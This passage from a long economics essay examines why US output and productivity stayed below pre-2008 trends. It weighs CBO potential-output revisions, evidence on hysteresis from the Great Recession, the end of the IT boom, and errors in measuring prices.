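Nobody has a very good explanation for the part that isn't due to demographics. Among people aged 25 to 54, participation rose between 2004 and 2013 in the poorer half of families and fell substantially in the richer half, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the job market had shut out the poor. Time-use surveys show that men spent 1.6 fewer hours a week on work and job search in 2015 than in 2007, and women 1.4 fewer. Most of the extra time went to leisure and personal care, not to study or unpaid work at home.

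### The shrinking estimates of potential output

The gap can also be split between what the economy could recover by putting idle workers and machines back to use and what it lost to lower potential output. Fernald (2015), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, estimated that lower potential output accounted for about three quarters of the 2013 gap between output and its pre-recession trend. Hall's figures imply a similar split, with unemployment and short hours making up a little under a quarter of the total. Fernald calls the old trends "overly optimistic", so much of the missing potential may never have existed, rather than been destroyed by the crisis.

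The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, lowered its estimate of potential output slowly. The estimate is based mainly on the potential labour force, the services that the capital stock provides, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector (CBO 2025). CBO calculates a trend growth rate for each input over the previous and current business cycles, tries to remove the effect of unemployment, and extends the trend into the future.

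At first, the CBO assumed that the economy would return fairly quickly to its old path. Then it cut its estimates again and again.

| Estimate published | Compared with estimate from | Potential output in | Cut, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | January 2007 | 2017 | 7.3 |
| February 2014 | February 2013 | 2023 | 1.5 |
| August 2014 | Earlier in 2014 | 2024 | 1 |
| Early 2015 | 2007 | 2017 | 9 |
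| 2017 | 2008 | Third quarter of 2016 | 10.4 |

The comparison with January 2007 comes from a CBO summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO’s Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. The one-year cut comes from CBO's *Economic Growth Is Projected to Be Solid in the Near Term*, and the Washington Examiner's *Budget crunchers now expect a permanently weaker economy* reported the August cut. Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* attributes about half of the 9 percent to a reassessment of trends that had begun before the recession. The other half combined the effects of the recession, the weak recovery and other factors, so it does not isolate the damage from the crisis.

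The last row uses figures from the Economic Policy Institute's *Lagging demand from Great Recession has also hurt economy's potential growth*, which sets the CBO's 2008 and 2017 estimates of potential output to 100 at the end of 2006. In the third quarter of 2016, actual output was 11.3 percent below the 2008 estimate but only 1 percent below the 2017 estimate. The CBO's downward revision therefore accounts for almost all of the original gap. Part of the revision covers the period before the recession, since the CBO lowered its estimate of potential growth during 2007 from 2.8 to 1.8 percent.

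Comparisons that start from older estimates show larger cuts. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* found that between 2005 and 2015 the CBO lowered its estimate of potential growth in the nonfarm business sector for 2000–2015 from 3.43 to 2.45 percent a year. That lowered the estimate of the sector's potential output in 2015 by 13.3 percent.

The CBO in effect treated the weak recovery as a loss in the level of output that the economy would eventually more than make up, rather than as a permanent fall in the growth rate. Bosworth notes that by 2014 it had cut its estimate of current potential output by 7 percent but raised its forecast of long-run growth. As a result, its projection of GDP in 2050 was higher than the one it had made in 2007.

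These cuts don't by themselves show that the lost output was gone for good, because official estimates of potential output also respond to temporary changes in GDP. *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, 2018) tracked how the estimates published at the time by the CBO, the Federal Reserve and international organisations changed after different kinds of shock. Changes in monetary policy affected GDP only temporarily, yet the estimates gradually moved in the same direction as GDP. The same thing happened after changes in government spending. When productivity changed, the estimates took several years to catch up.

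Coibion and colleagues reproduced this behaviour almost exactly with a weighted moving average of recent GDP growth. A long slump will therefore lower official estimates of potential whether or not it does permanent damage. When Coibion and colleagues counted only shocks with permanent effects on output as changes in potential, they found that output had fallen about 5 percent further below potential between early 2007 and early 2017. Other methods put this widening of the gap at 5 to 10 percent.

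A gap that large would mean much of the missing output was still recoverable. Coibion and colleagues point to idle industrial capacity, weak wage growth and low participation as signs of slack. Fernald and colleagues reply, in effect, that unemployment below 5 percent leaves little room for slack, but this again assumes the unemployment rate captures most of it.

### How the comparison changes the answer

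The 13.5 percent is the shortfall from the average of the recoveries that began in 1982, 1991 and 2001. Those years include much of the technology boom and the last of the rise in women's employment. Fernald and colleagues also report the shortfall without the cyclical adjustment, and the shortfall from a forecast using data up to mid-2009. The results, in percentage points a year, are very different.

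| | Earlier recoveries, unadjusted | Earlier recoveries, adjusted | 2009 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business output per person | 1.21 | 1.81 | 0.27 |
| Hours per person | 0.18 | 0.70 | −0.72 |
| Output per hour | 1.03 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| TFP part of output per hour | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Capital–output part | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Output per hour fell short by about one percentage point a year in every case, so the productivity result is robust. The contribution of hours changes sign. People worked less than the adjusted record of earlier recoveries implied, but more than the model predicted in 2009, partly because that forecast already allowed for the baby boomers' retirement. The conclusion that capital hardly mattered also depends on the cyclical adjustment. Without it, the capital–output ratio accounts for about two fifths of the productivity shortfall. The ratio normally falls in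 a recovery because output grows faster than capital, and it had further to fall after such a deep recession.

The economist J. W. Mason found an equally large shift using the CBO's forecasts. Mason's *Trend, Forecast and Actual* compares 2016 with the trend from 1990 to 2006, and then with the CBO's 2006 forecast.

| Difference in 2016, percent | From the 1990–2006 trend | From the CBO's 2006 forecast |
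|---|---|---|
| Output | −14.1 | −10.4 |
| Output per worker | −5.4 | −8.7 |
| Labour force | −9.2 | −1.8 |

Slower labour force growth is the main source of the output shortfall relative to the old trend, while productivity accounts for nearly all of the shortfall relative to the forecast. The CBO had predicted most of the labour force slowdown, but it had also expected productivity to grow faster than its old trend and make up for more than half of the loss. The trend is the better baseline for explaining why output growth differed from the 1990s, but the forecast is a better starting point for estimating the effect of the crisis. The shortfall from the forecast excludes changes that economists already expected, although it also includes any mistakes they had made about productivity.

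These comparisons can't establish why a component fell. A recession can't make a population older, so it can't have caused the ageing part of the decline in participation. But the TFP slowdown could be a coincidence or a result of the recession, as Equitable Growth's *Did the Great Recession reduce U.S. productivity growth?* points out. The rearranged formula can also hide a role for investment. If firms put off buying machines that would have brought better techniques, part of the lost output would appear as low TFP, while the capital–output ratio could look normal.

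## Testing whether the crisis caused lasting damage

Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers popularised the idea of hysteresis, or lasting damage from a temporary recession, in 1986, when European unemployment seemed to settle at a higher level after each recession. According to *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2023), most economists then dropped the subject for two calm decades. They took it up again after 2009, when estimates of potential output fell year after year. By 2014 Summers thought the crisis had confirmed hysteresis more strongly than anyone had expected.

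There is evidence for each way the crisis could have done lasting harm, but it is much stronger for lost jobs than for lost productivity. This matters because a forecaster most needs to explain slow productivity growth.

### Workers who did not return

People who spend a long time unemployed lose skills, employers grow wary of them, and some stop looking for work. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, tested whether this happened after 2007 by using administrative records to follow people from parts of the United States where unemployment rose by very different amounts. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in an area in 2007–09, the employment rate of people who had been living there was over 0.3 points lower in 2015. So if unemployment rose by 4 points in one area and 8 in another, the employment rate of people from the second area was over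 1.2 points lower six years after the recession ended.

Scaled up to the whole country, this effect accounts for over half of the fall in employment between 2007 and 2015 that ageing does not explain. Older people and low earners suffered most. Most of the damage followed a layoff. But even among workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, those in hard-hit areas were less likely to be working in 2015, so the number of layoffs does not fully explain why these areas did worse.

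This result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Fernald, Hall and colleagues that falling participation had little to do with the crisis. Yagan has better evidence about the cause, because a national drift towards leisure or early retirement should have affected hard-hit and lightly hit areas alike. The national total is less certain. Comparing areas shows only how much worse the hard-hit ones did, so scaling up the difference requires assuming that an area with no rise in unemployment would have suffered no lasting loss. If some employers moved work from the worst-hit areas to others, the true national loss is smaller than the estimate.

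A smaller workforce reduces output, but not necessarily output per hour. If the least productive workers drop out, output per hour goes up.

### Lost investment

Hall blamed the crisis for a large shortage of capital, but the size of the shortage depends on the growth accounting formula. In *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (2023), Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic looked for the same damage in Europe. They applied the rearranged formula to the United States, Britain, Germany, France, and an average of Italy and Spain.

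Slower TFP growth more than accounts for the whole slowdown in productivity growth after 2007. In each of these economies, capital and the make-up of the workforce together added at least as much to productivity growth in 2007–2019 as in 1995–2007. If the crisis had left capital scarce, a falling capital–output ratio should have lowered productivity. Investment fell sharply, but the capital stock responds slowly to investment, and output was growing slowly too.

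### Cuts to research and slower adoption of technology

The crisis could explain a decade of slow TFP growth only if it slowed the introduction of new techniques into production. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) argue that it did in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*.

Nobody publishes a national series on how fast firms adopt technology, so the evidence comes from surveys of 26 production technologies, from tufted carpets to CT scanners, that spread through British and American industry between 1947 and 2003. A technology's speed of diffusion is the growth rate of the ratio of adopters to potential users who have not yet adopted it. By this measure, a technology that spreads from 20 to 25 percent of firms in a year is moving as fast as one that spreads from 50 to 57 percent. After adjustment for the age of each technology, the estimated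 growth rate of the ratio is about 3.7 percentage points a year lower for every 1 percent that GDP per person lies below its trend.

The surveys end before the Great Recession, and there is little evidence from the recession itself. The spread of three internet technologies among British firms slowed to about a quarter of its average speed in 2009, then recovered to about 10 percent below average. The fees US companies paid to license new technologies also fell.

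Anzoategui and colleagues then built a model of the US economy in which research creates technologies and further spending puts them to use. A financial crisis takes the form of a sudden rush into safe assets, which works through the economy as follows:

1. Investors demand a higher return on anything risky, so firms cut research and adoption along with ordinary investment.
2. Fewer new technologies reach production, and TFP falls below its trend.
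3. The central bank would normally cut interest rates to limit the damage. Once rates are at zero it can't, so firms cut more deeply and TFP stays low for longer.

TFP fell by about 8 percentage points relative to trend between 2005 and 2015. Anzoategui and colleagues attribute about 6 of those points to changes in research and adoption. The rush to safety accounts for nearly all of the part of the decline due to these changes after 2007.

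But the 6 points include nearly three years before the recession, when the rush to safety played almost no role. Equitable Growth suggests that those years could reflect the 2001 recession, after which companies cut research spending sharply. The cuts went well beyond the technology bubble. Of 29 sectors with large research budgets, 19 reduced their spending, and computers and software had only the ninth and tenth largest declines. If these cuts slowed productivity a few years later, the early start of the slowdown is consistent with hysteresis from the 2001 recession.

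The model only partly supports this suggestion. Research spending fell by more around 2001 than weak demand could explain, so Anzoategui and colleagues infer that research had been growing less productive since the mid-1990s. That is closer to the technological explanation of the slowdown than to hysteresis.

Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic object more broadly that an estimated model of this kind always fits the data perfectly, because its shocks absorb whatever the rest of the model can't explain, and that a model with a different structure could divide the same decline among causes quite differently. The diffusion surveys provide one outside check. Adoption responds to the business cycle about half as strongly in the model as in the surveys, which is at the low end of the range the survey evidence allows. So the model probably doesn't overstate how much firms delay adoption in a recession, although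 its account of 2005 to 2007 remains much less certain.

### Firms that ran short of credit

In *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown*, Duval, Hong and colleagues (2020) used data on individual firms in many countries. They measured each firm's debt relative to its assets before the crisis, and how much of its debt fell due in 2008. They then compared how more and less vulnerable firms changed between the five years before the crisis and the five years after (Duval's 2017 slides describe the design). The due date is useful because even sound firms had to refinance at a very bad time if their debt fell due in 2008.

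Suppose TFP growth fell from 1.5 to 0.2 percent a year at the vulnerable firms and from 1.5 to 0.7 percent at the others. The first group slowed by 1.3 points and the second by 0.8, so the estimated effect of weak finances is the difference, 0.5 points. In the actual data, TFP growth fell further at the vulnerable firms and stayed lower for years, especially where credit tightened most. This extra decline accounts for about a third of the productivity slowdown within firms.

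The design can't identify the cause of the 0.8-point slowdown that both groups shared in the example. That slowdown might come from an older trend, or from crisis damage that affected all firms equally. The estimate of a third could also be too high if stronger firms gained the customers that weaker ones lost.

It also does not apply specifically to the United States. Huber, cited by Anzoategui and colleagues, found that bank distress in Germany led to lasting losses of output and productivity, and linked them to cuts in research. IMF work summarised by Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic suggests that the crisis did more lasting damage in continental Europe than in most other advanced economies. Tighter credit probably did reduce US productivity growth, but by less than the international average implies.

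### Weak demand at near-zero interest rates

Summers also offered an explanation for why the slump lasted so long, reviving the term "secular stagnation." Suppose households want to save so much, and firms want to invest so little, that only a real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) of −3 percent would bring total spending up to the economy's capacity. If inflation is 1.5 percent and the central bank can't push its rate below zero, the lowest real rate it can achieve is −1.5 percent. Spending then stays below capacity until people want to save less, inflation rises, or the government borrows and spends more.

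Combined with hysteresis, this argument also applies to long-run growth. Workers leave the labour force and firms cancel projects, so capacity shrinks towards the level of spending. Unemployment eventually returns to normal, but only because capacity has fallen. Low unemployment in 2016 is therefore weaker evidence against a shortage of demand than it seems.

Anzoategui and colleagues found that the zero floor on interest rates made the loss of TFP considerably worse. Furlanetto and colleagues found almost no such effect on output and employment. In one version of their statistical model, they replaced the data on investment with a "shadow rate", a measure of the Federal Reserve's policy that can fall below zero to reflect its other efforts to stimulate the economy. They then estimated what would have happened if the Fed had responded to events after 2007 as it had before, with no floor on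 rates, and the lasting losses were practically the same. Bond purchases may have made up for much of the missing rate cuts, or the damage may not have depended on interest rates. Either way, weak demand may have caused lasting harm even if the zero floor was not the reason.

### What happened after other recessions

Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found in 2008 that output losses after recessions are highly persistent, with financial crises among the worst cases. A single cause, such as bad news about technology, could produce both a recession and a lasting loss of output. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, in their 23-country study, therefore looked separately at 22 recessions that came with a deliberate effort to bring down inflation, which bad news about technology is less likely to have caused. Nearly two-thirds of these recessions left output permanently lower, a similar share to the full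 sample, and in a significant share of those cases growth was lower too. Laurence Ball, who studied the long-term damage from the Great Recession in rich countries, called a lasting fall in growth "super-hysteresis".

Kohlscheen, Moessner and Rees (2023), in *The shape of business cycles*, estimated the average loss from more than 50 recessions in 12 advanced economies since 1970. For each recession, they made two statistical forecasts of GDP five years after the peak, one made at the peak and the other three years later. The difference between the forecasts measures how much the recession lowered the economy's expected medium-run trend. On average, the trend fell by a little under half as much as output did.

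Judging by that average, the US shortfall looks too large to have come from an ordinary recession. GDP fell by 4.3 percent in the Great Recession, or about 7 percent relative to a trend rising by 2 percent a year. The average relationship implies a lasting loss of 2 to 3 percent from a fall of that size, compared with the 13.5 percent that Fernald, Hall and colleagues set out to explain. Financial crises do more harm than other recessions, so the lasting loss from this one could be much higher. The depth of a recession also explains only about 12 percent of the variation in lasting losses, and after about a quarter of recessions the trend was higher than before.

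Kohlscheen and colleagues also found that construction recovers unusually badly, which fits a recession that began with a housing bust. But construction also falls furthest after the biggest booms, so building in the 2010s probably looks low partly because it is being compared with a boom that should never have been so large.

Studies that separate effects on jobs from effects on output per worker are more useful for the productivity question. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic review several, including Blanchard (2018), Furceri and colleagues (2021), Oulton and Sebastiá-Barriel (2017), and Jordà and colleagues (2020).

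| Study | Events | Lasting effect on jobs | Lasting effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard | Efforts to lower inflation in 22 advanced countries | Higher unemployment up to 14 years later | Little, and often positive |
| Furceri and colleagues | Deep recessions in 18 advanced economies | Lower employment | Output per worker unchanged |
| Oulton and Sebastiá-Barriel | Financial crises, mostly before 2007 | Lower employment in advanced economies | TFP usually unchanged in advanced economies, lower in developing ones |
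| Jordà and colleagues | Monetary tightening in 17 advanced economies since 1890 | Little effect on hours | Lower TFP |

Jordà and colleagues are the exception, and Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic can't explain why the results differ. Financial crises can certainly reduce productivity in some countries. Research cited by Anzoategui and colleagues found that productivity fell for a sustained period in each of the East Asian economies that had a crisis in the 1990s. But in rich countries, most studies find that recessions do their lasting damage to employment.

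### Demand shocks with permanent effects

Furlanetto and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion from US data alone, using a method that doesn't require choosing recessions in advance. They used four quarterly series from 1983 to 2019: inflation, and growth in output per person, investment per person and the share of the population with a job.

1. They predict each series from the previous three quarters of all four. Whatever the predictions miss is a surprise.
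2. They treat the surprises as a mixture of four kinds of shock. A demand shock must move output and prices in the same direction for two quarters, because customers who spend less buy fewer goods and hold prices down. A supply shock must move them in opposite directions.
3. They require one demand shock and one supply shock to have no long-run effect on output or employment. The other two are free to have one, but the method doesn't force them to.
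4. They trace the effect of each shock over the following ten years.

| | Output and prices move together | Output and prices move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect allowed | Temporary demand shock | Temporary supply shock |
| Lasting effect allowed | Permanent demand shock | Permanent supply shock |

Demand shocks that permanently change output account for more than half of the unexpected variation in output, both in the short run and after ten years. They were also the most important driver of the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008. In standard theory, such shocks should hardly exist, because demand causes only temporary booms and slumps while supply determines output in the long run.

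After a contractionary shock of this kind, employment and investment are permanently lower. A larger share of the unemployed have been out of work for more than six months, participation falls for years, and more people apply for disability insurance, which few recipients leave. Black and Hispanic workers lose more jobs than white workers do.

An ageing population could produce a similar fall in employment, so Furlanetto and colleagues checked their result in two ways. They added wages to the model to separate out changes in labour supply, and permanent demand shocks were still by far the main driver of output. They also repeated the analysis using the employment of prime-age men, who are too young for ordinary retirement, and demand played a larger role.

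Output per worker hardly changes, because several effects roughly cancel. At first, machines stand idle and staff have less to do, which lowers output per worker. But the remaining workers have more equipment each, and the least productive workers tend to lose their jobs first, which both raise it. Later, firms use their staff and equipment fully again, but years of low investment and research have reduced capital per worker and TFP. So cuts to research do seem to lower TFP, as Anzoategui and colleagues argue, but not by enough to lower output per worker. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic note that most of the estimates for these separate components are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

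If a crisis permanently lowers the share of people in work by 3 percent and leaves output per worker unchanged, the level of output per person is permanently 3 percent lower. That drop in employment could explain part of the missing labour in the growth accounts, but none of the shortfall in productivity growth of about one percentage point a year.

The method could not have detected a permanent fall in the growth rate, because growth in the model always returns to a fixed average. A shock can therefore change the growth rate only temporarily, though it can permanently change the level of output. Maffei-Faccioli (2021) used a model in which demand can affect long-run growth, and found some evidence that it does.

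### How much depends on the 1970s

Luca Benati and Thomas Lubik searched for permanent demand shocks in data from 1954 to 2019 and found only weak evidence for them. When Furlanetto and colleagues extended their sample back to 1949, their results weakened too. Supply shocks then explained most of the lasting variation in output, and the probability of any hysteresis was low, though not zero. Even starting the sample in 1978 instead of 1983 overturned their main finding.

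This is because the method depends on whether output and prices move together. They have mostly moved together since 1983, but in the late 1970s and early 1980s inflation was high while output was weak. The swings in those few years were so large that they outweigh the following 37 years in the calculation. Furlanetto and colleagues therefore argue that a model with fixed coefficients shouldn't mix the two periods.

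This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the claim. If demand left lasting damage only after 1983, something about the economy must have changed, and the model doesn't identify what. They tested the method on artificial data, and it correctly detected whether they had built in hysteresis. But the structure of that artificial economy never changes, so the test can't show how well the method works on a real economy whose structure does.

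The finding is more robust in other respects. It doesn't depend on the Great Recession, since the results are only slightly weaker with data that end in 2007. It also remains in models where average growth can change in 2008 or drift gradually. This second check matters because a fall in trend growth can look like a series of permanent shocks.

### Sumner's five slumps

The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in 2017, argued that the recession could not explain slow productivity growth. A shortage of capital makes new capital more valuable, so firms should invest more and productivity should grow faster than usual until the shortage ends. If the recession had pushed productivity below its proper level, productivity growth in the 2010s should have been high, but it was low.

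This is a good argument against lost investment as the cause. It is weaker against lost research, because a cancelled project leaves nothing for firms to catch up on. When firms postpone adoption, however, they build up a backlog of unused technologies, and growth should run above trend once adoption returns to its normal rate. That could take many years, and a forecaster who saw the rebound might credit it to a newer technology.

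Sumner also pointed out that US growth was faster than normal after each of five earlier deep slumps, in 1920–21, 1929–33, 1937–38, 1974–75 and 1981–82. Anyone who thinks that deep slumps reduce growth needs a special explanation for all five. Sumner preferred to accept one coincidence, that the slowdown began at about the same time as the Great Recession.

Anzoategui and colleagues do explain why the 1981–82 recession didn't cause similar lasting damage. Aggressive monetary and fiscal policy produced a quick recovery, so firms had little time to fall behind in research and in adopting new technology. After 2009, interest rates were stuck at zero and a political fight over the national debt ruled out more stimulus. The 1930s are harder to explain this way. That slump was longer and deeper, and interest rates were also very low, yet productivity grew very fast despite mass unemployment, as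 Sumner told a reader who objected.

On productivity, however, 1974–75 is a poor example for Sumner. GDP rebounded after that recession, but labour productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1996, about half its earlier rate. So a deep recession and a long productivity slowdown have coincided twice since the Second World War. In both cases, the best estimate of when TFP growth slowed is before the recession, which suggests that the slowdown may have contributed to the recession rather than the other way round. Sumner thinks this happened in 2008. In his account, slower productivity growth lowered the interest rate the economy needed, and monetary policy was too tight because the Fed failed to notice.

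Another reader objected that the worst years for labour productivity came after the recession. By that reader's calculation, productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year in 2005–2010 but by only 0.5 percent a year in 2011–2016. A third reader offered an explanation that involves no change in the trend. Firms laid off their least productive workers, which raised average productivity in 2009 and 2010, and then slowly hired such workers back, which held the average down. Furlanetto and colleagues found that the least productive workers lose their jobs first, which supports this explanation, though rehiring alone probably can't account for a six-year slump.

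### A common shock or a common trend

Productivity growth slowed in all the large advanced economies. The two obvious explanations are that the crisis hit them all at about the same time, or that the flow of new ideas slowed for everyone. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic used the timing of the slowdown to choose between these explanations.

In the United States, TFP peaked in the first quarter of 2006 and fell for nearly two years before the recession began. In Britain, France and Germany, its trend seemed to change only after 2007, which looks like an effect of the crisis.

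But the European timing fits both explanations. Productivity is highest in the United States, and firms elsewhere grow partly by adopting techniques that American firms already use. The IMF has estimated that TFP gains take three to four years to spread from US industries to European ones, and Britain's speed-up in the 1990s came several years after the American one. A slowdown that began in the United States around 2005 would therefore have reached Europe in 2008 or 2009, during the crisis.

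Break tests don't help much in deciding whether the crisis caused lasting damage. Tests that don't assume a date rarely find a significant break in European TFP growth around the recession. A test that assumes a break after 2007 gives a strong result for France and Britain, but economists chose that date because they had already seen the data. European TFP relative to the US level shows no significant break, as we would expect from any cause that affected both Europe and the US.

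Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, use 118 economic indicators to estimate that growth in the euro area's potential output slowed after the crisis and had still not regained its earlier pace in late 2024. Temporary damage from the crisis should have faded by then, although the euro area's 2011–12 debt crisis and the pandemic may also have held growth down.

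Because of the timing of the US slowdown, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic still gave the common trend an important role in the version they published in 2025. They don't rule out that the recession made the slowdown worse, particularly in some European countries. Nobody can observe how TFP would have behaved without the recession.

The size of any added damage depends on how fast TFP would have grown without the crisis, which can't be observed. US TFP grew by 0.26 percent a year in 2007–2014. If it would otherwise have kept growing at the 0.32 percent a year of the previous three years, the crisis lowered TFP by less than half a percent by 2014. If those three years were a temporary dip and growth would have recovered to 1 percent a year, the crisis lowered TFP by about 5 percent. In other rich countries, TFP usually survived financial crises intact, which suggests an estimate near the low end.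 But the evidence on indebted firms and delayed adoption makes a loss near zero hard to believe.

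## Testing the technology and measurement explanations

US productivity growth slowed before the crisis, so something else must have started the slowdown. The two main possible explanations are the end of a boom driven by computers and the internet, and a growing error in the official figures.

### A boom that ran its course

A new technology can raise productivity growth for years without raising it permanently. Suppose output per hour grows by 1.5 percent a year, and information technology (IT) lets firms produce 14 percent more per hour once they have reorganised around it. If the reorganisation takes ten years, growth runs at about 2.8 percent for those ten years and then drops back to 1.5 percent, even though firms keep the 14 percent gain.

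The US figures look much like this. Labour productivity growth nearly doubled for about ten years and then fell back, and TFP growth fits the pattern even better. It was 0.53 percent a year in 1978–95, 1.82 percent in 1995–2004 and 0.49 percent in 2004–14, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*

Byrne and colleagues think that by the mid-2000s firms had made the easiest improvements. Manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers had made one-off savings in stock, waste and staff by using IT to reorganise the whole supply chain, and many firms had streamlined middle management and office work.

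Fernald's 2015 study of potential output tested this account against the idea that the housing and finance bubble had distorted productivity. Such a distortion should have shown up in industries such as construction and finance, and in the states where housing boomed most. The industry and state data didn't fit that explanation. Fernald instead found the slowdown in industries that make IT or use it intensively.

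Byrne and colleagues' industry figures support this. Wholesale and retail trade, which had gained a lot from IT, raised national TFP growth before 2004 and lowered it afterwards. IT producers' contribution had been shrinking since 2000. The timing in construction and finance doesn't fit a burst bubble as the cause of the slowdown. Construction lowered TFP growth substantially in 2004–07, during the housing boom, but not afterwards, and finance contributed more after 2007 than before.

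DeLong (2014) drew a different conclusion from Fernald's numbers. Fernald's series for potential output grew by 3.2 percent a year from 2003 through 2007 and by only 1.45 percent a year after that, so the big drop coincides with the recession. But potential output depends on the labour force and the capital stock as well as TFP, and both grew more slowly after 2007. The 2003–2007 period also includes the last of the fast productivity years. DeLong therefore has a good argument that the crisis reduced potential output, but a weaker one that it started the TFP slowdown.

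Another objection is that unusually strong demand for most of 1995–2004 may have caused part of the boom. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* suggests that it could account for 30 to 50 percent of the period's exceptional growth. Firms that can't find enough workers have a strong reason to invest in saving labour. If so, weak demand after 2007 could have kept productivity growth low by weakening that incentive, and the end of the boom and the damage from the crisis would be partly the same thing. But the timing doesn't fit well, because TFP growth had slowed by 2005, when unemployment was falling.

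### Gordon's longer view and the rising cost of ideas

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, regards the years around 2000 as a brief interruption of a slowdown that began in the early 1970s. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and other great inventions made the half-century from 1920 to 1970 exceptional, and that nothing since has matched them. Since 1970, TFP has grown about a third as fast as it did in those fifty years. On this view, growth fell back because the country could make those gains only once, not because something went wrong in 1973 or 2005. As a small example, Fernald estimated in 1999 that building the interstate highways substantially raised productivity growth in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the effect ran out.

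Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, accepts that growth slowed but is more hopeful than Gordon about future growth. According to the American Economic Association, Syverson compares IT with electrification, which brought two decades of slow productivity growth, a decade of fast growth, another slowdown and then a second wave. IT had not had a second wave when Syverson made the comparison. One precedent can't establish that it will have one, but it shows that a slowdown after a decade of fast growth doesn't have to mean a technology is exhausted.

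A related argument is that new ideas cost more to find. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), treat growth as the product of two things:

growth = number of researchers × research productivity.

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity falls by roughly 5 percent a year, halving about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growth constant. If research effort grew by only 3 percent a year, growth of 2.0 percent would fall to about 1.6 percent over a decade.

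A gradual change like that can't explain why growth sped up in 1995 or why it halved about ten years later. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic therefore treat the increasing difficulty of finding ideas as a background trend, with the IT boom raising growth for a time while the underlying rate was declining. They also cite research suggesting that the boom may eventually have reduced firms' incentives to innovate. The estimate for the whole economy has another weakness, because it uses measured productivity growth as the output of research. If official figures miss a growing part of that output, research productivity has fallen by less than it seems. The estimate for chips avoids this problem because it uses transistor counts.

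### How an error could create a false slowdown

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If a company sells as many laptops as last year at the same price, but each laptop is 20 percent better, real output has risen by about 20 percent. If the price index misses the improvement, measured real output does not rise.

Free services cause a different problem. When someone replaces road maps with a free app, they get better directions but GDP falls, because the national accounts treat the app as advertising that other firms buy rather than as household consumption.

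Statisticians also miss some investment in what economists call intangible capital. They count software, research and artistic works, but not most of what firms spend on training staff, reorganising work or building a brand.

All three errors make growth look too low, but they make measured growth slow down only if they get bigger, because true growth is measured growth plus the error. In the 1990s, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that overlooked quality improvements in new goods were worth at least 0.5 percent a year. Mobile phones and video recorders had entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had dropped by some 80 percent.

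The table applies an error of that size to the business-sector figures from Byrne and colleagues.

| Annual growth in output per hour, percent | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| True, if the error is always 0.5 points | 3.76 | 1.94 | 1.82 |
| True, if the error grows from 0.5 to 2.32 points | 3.76 | 3.76 | 0 |

A constant error, however large, leaves the slowdown unchanged. To eliminate it, the error would have to grow by 1.82 points a year.

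### Correcting the prices of computers and software

Byrne and colleagues tested this by correcting the figures for both periods with the same methods. They found serious errors in the recent data. Since 2010, for example, the official quality-adjusted price index for personal computers had moved almost exactly in line with the average price of a computer, as if computers had stopped improving. From 1993 to 2014, the official price index for storage equipment fell 12 percent a year, while the price of a gigabyte on a hard disk fell 35 percent a year.

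The error for computers did get worse. The corrected price index fell 8 points a year faster than the official one in 1995–2004 and 12 points a year faster in the following decade. But the United States had largely stopped making computers by then. Computers and communications equipment shrank from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent by 2014. An error of 8 points in 2.9 percent of output lowers measured growth by about 0.23 points a year, while an error of 12 points in 0.5 percent lowers it by only 0.06.

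Their full calculation, which also covers semiconductors and uses production shares for every year, gives a similar result. Each row below adds a correction to the row above it.

| Figures used | Labour productivity growth, 1995–2004 | Labour productivity growth, 2004–14 | Slowdown | TFP slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| Computer and communications prices | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.96 | 1.46 |
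| Software and specialised equipment prices | 3.64 | 1.63 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
| Uncounted intangible investment | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 | 1.37 |

The corrections raise labour productivity growth in both periods, but they raise it more during the boom. The slowdown therefore becomes larger.

TFP changes less because investment goods are both an output and an input. Suppose investment makes up 20 percent of output, capital earns a third of all income, and official statistics understate investment growth by 3 points a year. True output then grows 0.6 points a year faster than measured. In the long run, though, capital also grows 3 points faster than measured, which accounts for an additional 1 point of output growth. True TFP growth is therefore 0.4 points lower than the official figure.

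Some other corrections reduce the slowdown. When American firms switched to cheaper suppliers abroad, mainly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the statistics missed part of the saving, which understated the volume of imports and overstated US growth by about 0.1 points a year during the boom. After 2004, the statistics missed about 0.05 points of growth a year from better techniques for extracting oil and gas, and smaller amounts from faster internet connections and online shopping. Together these corrections reduce the slowdown by about 0.2 points. With all the corrections included, the labour productivity slowdown is still slightly larger than in the published data.

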